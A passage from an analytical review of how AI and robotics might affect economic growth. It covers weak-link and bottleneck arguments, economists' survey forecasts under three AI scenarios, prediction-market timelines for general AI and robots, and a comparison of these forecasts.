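where $g_K$ is the growth rate of the stock of machines and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to machines in the consumer industries. If the stock grows by 30% a year and that share is a third, people's consumption grows by 10% a year. With a lower elasticity, it would eventually depend on how fast the remaining workers became more productive, however many machines there were.

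Robots that lacked broad cognitive ability probably wouldn't get that far. A factory that makes machines also needs people to redesign parts and find new suppliers, so the number of engineers would limit how many factories could open. Such robots are also unlikely. At the end of 2026, AI is better at office work than at pouring a drink, and a robot that could run an unfamiliar building site would have to read drawings and spot mistakes in them.

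### Weak links in an economy

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones expand. For example, as televisions get cheaper, people buy all they want and spend more of their money on nurses and teachers. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) and concluded that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

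Research can have weak links too. The Gradient gives the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and move fluids between test tubes. Even if AI summarises the papers instantly, the scientist still has to handle the test tubes before writing the next paper. A robot that could do laboratory work might therefore speed up research more than another improvement in software.

Jones and Tonetti used this idea to explain past growth. They calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the usual pace, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines don't do soon limit the gains from better machines, so most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks. If that is right, a robot that takes on new kinds of work should add much more to growth than a faster welding arm.

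The historical data are shaky, though. Nobody has a record of which tasks American firms automated in each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a measurement they call "heroic". On ChatGPT's figures, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

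Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, with AI helping to produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they all improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, because automation could come sooner than Jones allows for.

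According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, even though he expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. He also warns that weak links could make some dangers arrive sooner. A hacker with a powerful AI could disrupt the whole financial system by damaging one part that everything else depends on.

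Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously they take these constraints. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fall in between. In 2023 they reviewed the case for explosive growth and nine objections to it, including bottlenecks and regulation, and judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought nobody yet had grounds for high confidence in it.

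### An estimate of less than 1%

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on it, which gave a total gain of less than 1% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points a year.

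Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, apparently Acemoglu's, that AI will add about 1% to GDP over a decade, because it essentially assumes that AI keeps its 2023 abilities. The criticism seems fair, since a ten-year estimate that relies on a fixed share of affected work can be badly out of date after a year. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real, paid freelance computer projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2.

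The multiplication is still a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a given set of abilities, as long as the changes are small. It is also a good check on claims about existing robots. The Remote Labor Index includes no physical work, so the jump in its scores is no reason to raise an estimate of what robots will save a hospital or a farm.

### One task in twenty

In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom machines had replaced at the other 19 could all move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that somebody would probably have automated the last task by then too.

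The arithmetic is sound, and it is even cautious. Binder implicitly assumes that people can't make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, which is an elasticity of zero. At 0.3, output could rise 72-fold. Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which machines never learn 5% of tasks, but their simple formula holds the output of those tasks fixed, so at the same elasticity output rises only 3.6-fold. Whether displaced workers can move explains the whole difference between 3.6 and 72. (Their full simulations do let workers concentrate on the remaining tasks.)

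Binder's figure could be too high for two reasons. He treats every task as taking the same amount of labour. If the one task in 20 that still needs people already occupied a fifth of all workers, as might be true of personal care broadly defined, moving everyone else into it would allow only fivefold growth. The displaced workers would also have to be good at the remaining task. Most people can learn to serve meals in a nursing home, but few could become surgeons.

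Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, so if output doubled every year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the last tasks before the economy reached the limit. They would have 13 years if output doubled every three years, and 87 years at the world's recent growth rate of 3.5%. Even if they automated none of those tasks, the economy could grow at 30% a year for more than 11 years before then. That would satisfy any definition of "transformative" based on a growth rate, unless the definition required the growth to last longer.

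The tasks that are hardest to automate may be easier for robots than for software. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might still do for several decades include running a kindergarten, sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring a renovated building. A sufficiently general robot could do the rewiring. The Gradient's essay argues that growth is highly unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in handling physical objects, because housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve a great deal of physical work. It gave tying shoelaces as an example of what robots couldn't do, but robots can now sometimes lace a shoe, so lists like these can date quickly.

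### Organisations and the law

People sometimes keep jobs that machines could do. London Underground train drivers earn nearly twice the national median, according to an essay in The Gradient, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades. The essay also cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on the twentieth century, which found that how intensively countries used new technologies explains a large part of the differences in their incomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is at stake.

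Binder thinks slow adoption would cause a delay of a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks adopting such an AI would be more like hiring a skilled worker than building a railway, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. His argument is more convincing for software than for robots. A firm can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants robots to lift patients has to buy and insure them, widen some doors, and persuade nurses to work with them.

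Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative but expect its pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They object to treating a bottleneck as the end of the argument, as a sceptic might. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds new drugs quickly, so they want to ask whether some testing could happen in computer simulations, or whether regulators could work differently.

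Drug trials also show that some bottlenecks only delay a benefit, while others limit its size. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Instant discovery would cut the wait for a new drug from 12 years to eight, a modest gain. But if AI found ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could test them all at the same time, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after the first eight years. A shortage of patients willing to take part in trials could limit that increase.

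### Work that people want other people to do

Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer to have a person do them. In their review, Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people may remain in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, although engines now do most of the work that horses and sails once did.

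Suppose people spent 80% of their income on services from other people, and the supply of those services couldn't grow, while the quantity of everything else grew by 50% a year. GDP would grow by about 10% a year. If the share spent on human services rose to 95%, GDP growth would fall to 2.5%, even though the quantity of everything else was still growing by 50% a year.

Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and that people may want to keep jobs such as babysitting and singing, but he argues that this wouldn't stop physical production from doubling every year. He and the weak-link economists could both be right, because he measures physical output and they measure GDP. His measure would be more useful to a general worried about a rival's drone factories, and GDP would be more useful to a parent looking for a kindergarten place.

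### Delays and caps

Whether a limit delays growth or caps output depends on what would have to happen to remove it.

| Limit | Effect | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms take years to reorganise around robots | Delays the gains once | Time and competition |
| Every new factory waits for a permit | Slows growth for as long as the rule lasts | Faster permits |
| Machines can't do 5% of tasks | Caps output, at 20 times its starting level or more if workers can move | Better machines |
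| The law requires a person to do a task | Caps that service, and anything that depends on it | A change in the law |
| Customers want a person | Caps that service but not factory output | A change in taste |

To estimate how much a human task will hold back growth, forecasters should look at how many other industries depend on it, as well as how many people do it. A law requiring a human engineer to approve each new power station could slow almost everything, because factories need electricity, whereas a law requiring human babysitters would do little to slow steel production.

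While growth is still speeding up, it can be hard to tell whether tasks that need people will delay explosive growth or prevent it. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually learn every task or never learn the last 3%. After that, growth explodes if machines learn every task and falls towards 0.5% a year if they don't.

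## What have forecasters predicted, and why do they disagree?

Many forecasters expect AI and robots with very broad abilities by the early 2030s, but the typical economist doesn't expect economic growth to leave its historical range even then. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from how the questions are worded. One group may be forecasting when a machine will first assemble a model car, and another when AI will do nearly all paid work as cheaply as people. The disagreement about growth is more fundamental, because it persists even when everyone assumes machines with the same abilities.

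### Three scenarios for 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate. Only two of these economists came from a group of especially well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

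Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Robots do this in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix plumbing problems they come across |
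| Factories | Robots do specific, repetitive tasks | Robots switch tasks without extensive reprogramming | Robots do every task, including the most dexterous |
| Roads | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Software | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
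| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, from 12.6% (superforecasters) to 18.1% (the public). Respondents were estimating which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030 as the best overall match, so a world with brilliant software and clumsy robots might count as "rapid". The questionnaire also included an earlier group of experts' forecast that 22.3% of such a panel would choose the rapid scenario, which may have influenced respondents' answers.

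### Growth of 3.5% a year

Karger and colleagues then asked for forecasts of the US economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table gives each group's median forecasts. Respondents saw a 10% chance that growth would exceed the rate in the "high" column.

| Group | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid scenario | High forecast, rapid scenario | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
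|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to fall in the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million workers, to AI. The economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6%, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. They also expected workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%.

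These would be large changes, but none would be unprecedented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, notes that US growth last exceeded 3.5% over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was for total factor productivity (TFP) to grow 2.5% a year, compared with about 1% now. That is slightly below the threshold of at least three times the historical average set by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues. Output growth of 3.5% is also far below Davidson's 30%.

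Economists also forecast growth of 3.3% a year for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario, but that scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. The machines might not exist until after the forecast period, so we can learn little about their effect from the 3.3% forecast.

The later forecast, for 2045–49, could miss a boom that ended before then. If growth jumped to 10% a year throughout the 2030s and then settled down, the economy would be 2.6 times as large after that decade, but a forecast of 3.5% for 2045–49 could still be correct. One economist explained that AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it, so growth in 2045–49 would depend on whether adoption had already finished. But most respondents probably weren't imagining such a boom. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for the typical household's income in 2050 was $100,000 after inflation, only 24%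 more than in 2023. A boom in the 2030s would be compatible with that forecast only if nearly all the gains went to other households.

### Did respondents imagine full automation?

Robots could probably meet the rapid scenario's description without being transformative. The scenario gives them remarkable abilities in homes and advanced factories, but it does not mention building sites, farms or hospitals. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation or social norms could prevent people from using them. They also required AI to be inexpensive, but defined this by the cost of computation, so a robot with a million-dollar body would qualify if its software were cheap to run.

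The employment forecasts suggest that respondents expected people to keep doing much of the work that robots could do. In the rapid scenario, economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050. They expected this growth even though the category includes transport and warehousing and the scenario has robotaxis that can drive anywhere. The economists also expected generative AI to assist with only 62% of working hours by 2050. When respondents departed from the scenario in their written explanations, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics than it described.

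Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology takes a long time to spread. Several compared AI with electricity and the personal computer. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote. Asterisk's debate gives the current example of Waymo, which has working self-driving technology but will need years to expand until most taxis are driverless. Denain and Rivière similarly expect robot production to lag behind even an overnight jump in ability.

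The survey's 3.5% and Binder's estimate that output could double every one to three years rest on different assumptions. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that their owners reinvest much of the output. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if machines *could* do most of the work.

Even so, 3.5% looks low for the scenario as written. By 2045 the robots would have existed for about 15 years, long enough for factories to build a great many. Growth would stay that low only if something else held it back, such as slow-moving firms, legal limits or tasks that still needed people. Those are possible, but Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have relied too heavily on historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. A clearer question would be how fast the economy would grow in a year when machines did 90% of paid work.

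### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If $Y$ is growth and $S$ is the scenario, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S])$$

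The first term is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. They then divided each term into people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. The shares for economists were:

| Source of variance | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Participation in 2050 |
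|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between people within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between people about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between forecasters. They disagree much more about the economic effects of a given scenario than about the pace of AI.

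A rough calculation suggests that the economists' growth forecasts differ less because of disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is than because of disagreement about growth within it. The middle half of the economists gave the scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The median growth forecast among all the economists for 2045–49 was only one point higher in that scenario than overall, so this difference changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. When they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 3.0% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.5 points.

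The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that rapid AI would have a modest effect. For people who thought rapid AI would raise growth by 27 percentage points, the same disagreement about its probability would change expected growth by 3.6 points. Cunningham could be right about the gap between economists and the most optimistic people at AI companies, while Karger and colleagues are right about disagreements among economists. Karger and colleagues' AI experts were more divided than the economists, and at least a quarter of them gave 10% or more as their central forecast for growth in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario.

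The later forecasts also mix disagreement about AI with disagreement about economics. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in 2045, and one economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three. Two people who both assume the rapid scenario may therefore disagree about AI in the 2040s, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may have imagined different machines under the same label, but they think the effect was small. Their evidence does show that economists would still disagree about growth even if they all expected rapid AI progress by 2030.

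### A model car and a "unified" system

On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will be announced. The question comes from Matthew Barnett, who also estimated the effects of automating remote work. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria. A single system must be able to:

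- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once it has a suitable robot body;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a question-and-answer test developed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer to each.

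The system must also be "unified" enough to explain its answers, for example, or report its progress while it builds the car. It should not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for such tasks. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts can settle the question.

These criteria leave room for dispute. One successful assembly is enough, with no limit on time or cost, so a robot that built the car after 19 failures could count. The requirement to reach 75% in *every* subject may be harder to meet than it sounds because some test questions are flawed. Gema and colleagues reported in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 57% of the virology questions they checked in the Hendrycks test contained errors, so a strict judge might reject a system for disagreeing with a wrong answer key.

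The word "unified" is the hardest to apply to robots. Suppose a language model reads the instructions and directs a separate vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the arms. The language model could explain its answers and report on the car, so the pair would pass the practical tests. But the VLA would be a sub-system specialised in movement, which the question seems to exclude. If such a pair built the car in 2029 and no single network could do so until 2032, two forecasters who expected the same machines could give dates three years apart.

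*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question, had an estimate of October 2033 five years after it opened. By the second half of 2026, the estimate was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Over the same period, the estimate for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot skills, moved from August 2027 to September 2027, so the expected delay between the two fell from about six years to three. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but the weaker question also has awkward criteria, including a test on an old Atari game that developers may have little reason to run.

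Manifold's estimate for the same criteria was 2036. It differs from Metaculus's partly because Manifold's market had few traders, and partly because the two sites summarise forecasts differently. Metaculus shows a median, while Manifold shows an average over dates as late as 2100. If forecasters put 90% of the probability on 2030 and 10% on 2090, the median would be 2030 and the average 2036.

Metaculus forecasters also expect world output to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, fast enough to double in just under ten years. They expect only 39.7% of Americans to have jobs by then, whereas the economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario imply that about 52% of adults would still be working in 2050. However, only 35 people answered the Metaculus question about growth, and 28 the one about jobs.

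### Computers, houses and a $20,000 robot

Narrower questions about robots avoid the problem of defining general AI. In 2026 Metaculus announced an Epoch AI series on robotics. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, which lists questions by one of the site's forecasters, estimates that general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gives an estimate of 13 August 2030. That is close to the date for the system that assembles a model car, which makes sense because both jobs involve handling many small parts.

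Both estimates assume rapid progress from the few assembly skills that robots had in Epoch AI's February assessment. The house estimate comes from only 16 people and the computer estimate from only 19. Neither question covers how many houses or computers robots would build.

Other questions on the list are about money and factories. Forecasters give an 80% chance that before 2031 a government or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. They expect four or five robotics companies to be worth over $100 billion before 2032, and Chinese firms to ship about two-thirds of the world's high-precision reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints) by the end of 2030. All of this could happen without any robot becoming capable of general work.

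Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters gave this a 41.9% chance in October 2025, based on 70 forecasts, and a 74% chance in 2026, based on 112. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since several humanoids already cost less than $20,000. The answer depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and how well the robot has to learn. Forecasters list uncertainty about these criteria among their reasons to expect a "yes". A robot that copied a few simple chores from videos might qualify without being much use to its owner.

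Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is stricter in one respect because the robot must do household chores "to a high level of reliability" before 2030. Traders put the chance at 49% in December 2025. People could reasonably think a cheap robot that learns from video is more likely than a dependable one. But the Manifold figure predates the autumn of 2026, when language models became much better at controlling robots, so the gap may also reflect newer information.

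### Ten conditions multiplied together

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer reached a far lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They then listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened:

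| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make enough of them | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
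| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%, and removing the condition about robots raises it only to 0.7%. The cost of running AI affects the result much more. That cost was still a serious obstacle for robots in 2026. Playground reported that a language model cost $12 for a three-minute attempt at a hard task, or $240 an hour.

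The usual objection to dividing an event into many steps is that it tends to make the event look too unlikely, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He pointed to an August 2015 estimate by the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. The example shows how the method can go wrong, though one surprise doesn't prove that the method is bad.

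Suppose there are five steps, and each has a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 3%. Now suppose that AI research is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that each step has a 90% chance of success if research is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now 30%. Success at the first step is evidence that research is easy, so the chance of success at the second rises to 82%. A forecaster who didn't raise that chance enough would greatly underestimate the chance that all five succeed.

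Sanders and Allyn-Feuer used conditional probabilities, so their arithmetic is valid, but they may not have raised the later ones enough. For example, AI that learned faster than people could help design cheaper chips and better robots. Small changes also compound over ten steps. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. If it were 80%, the overall probability would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. The list is more useful for showing what has to go right than for deciding between 0.4% and 10%.

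### Explosive growth and earlier arrivals

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, debated whether AI that could do most of what human workers do would lead to explosive growth, roughly ten times faster than rich countries are used to. Besiroglu thought this more likely than not, because AI would let the number of workers and researchers grow along with output. Clancy thought it possible but unlikely, because he expected slow experiments, regulation and hard-to-automate tasks to keep limiting progress. Both largely took the AI as given and disagreed about its effect on the economy, as the respondents did in the later survey.

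Karger and colleagues report that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, in a separate review, gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Someone who accepted this conditional estimate, but thought such AI had a 60% chance of arriving in time and that explosive growth was impossible without it, would put the overall chance at about 30%.

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution rather than by a growth rate. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. In 2021 he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

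The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a different kind of event and expects it much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The group's earlier forecasting model defined the second milestone by cognitive tasks, so AI could reach it before any robot could clean a kitchen.

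### Which forecasts can be compared?

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Probability or estimate | Physical work required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 | Likely | No |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Apparently not |
| Metaculus | Robot under $20,000 learns from video | Before 2030 | 74% | Yes |
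| Manifold | Reliable general household robot | Before 2030 | 49% | Yes |
| Metaculus | Robots on sale can build a PC | August 2030 | Median date | Yes |
| Metaculus | General AI system passes four tests | November 2030 | Median date | Yes, one model car |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid scenario is the best match | End of 2030 | 14% | Yes, in homes and factories |
| Metaculus | Robots can build a small house | August 2032 | Median date | Yes |
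| Karnofsky | Transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution | By 2036 | At least 10% | No |
| Sanders and Allyn-Feuer | Nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | By 2043 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | None; US growth in the rapid scenario | 2045–49 | 3.5% a year | Yes, in the scenario |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth, if AI can broadly replace labour | By 2100 | About 50% | Yes, in effect |
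| Clancy and Besiroglu | Growth about ten times the usual rate, if AI can do most work | After such AI arrives | Clancy: unlikely; Besiroglu: more likely than not | Probably |

The dates for the computer, the house and the general AI system are the easiest to compare, because all three come from Metaculus and are about what machines can do. The two forecasts for household robots have the same deadline, but one is about price and learning and the other is about reliability.

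Other rows can be compared by asking whether one event requires another. If $A$ cannot happen without $B$, then by any given date

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

Metaculus's even odds for general AI by late 2030 are compatible with the economists' 14% for the rapid scenario, because one successful demonstration is much easier to achieve. Cheap robots that could do nearly any job would surely be able to build a model car, but a robot that could build a model car would not necessarily be cheap or able to do nearly any job.

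The economists' 14% is harder to reconcile with Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's 0.4%. If both were right, a world that reached the rapid scenario in 2030 would have at most about a 3% chance of reaching transformative AGI in the 13 years to 2043. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer also clearly disagree with the AI Futures Project. They put the chance of meeting their first two conditions, which concern software alone, at 24% by 2043. AI that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would presumably meet both, and the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of such AI before 2028.

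The growth forecasts should be kept separate from the forecasts of dates because they describe what would follow if the machines arrived. A person could consistently expect capable robots by 2031 and growth of 3.5% in the 2040s. The economists' forecast and Erdil and Besiroglu's are the closest pair, but they differ in that the economists were forecasting one five-year period in the United States, and their scenario did not include the assumption that machines had actually replaced most workers.
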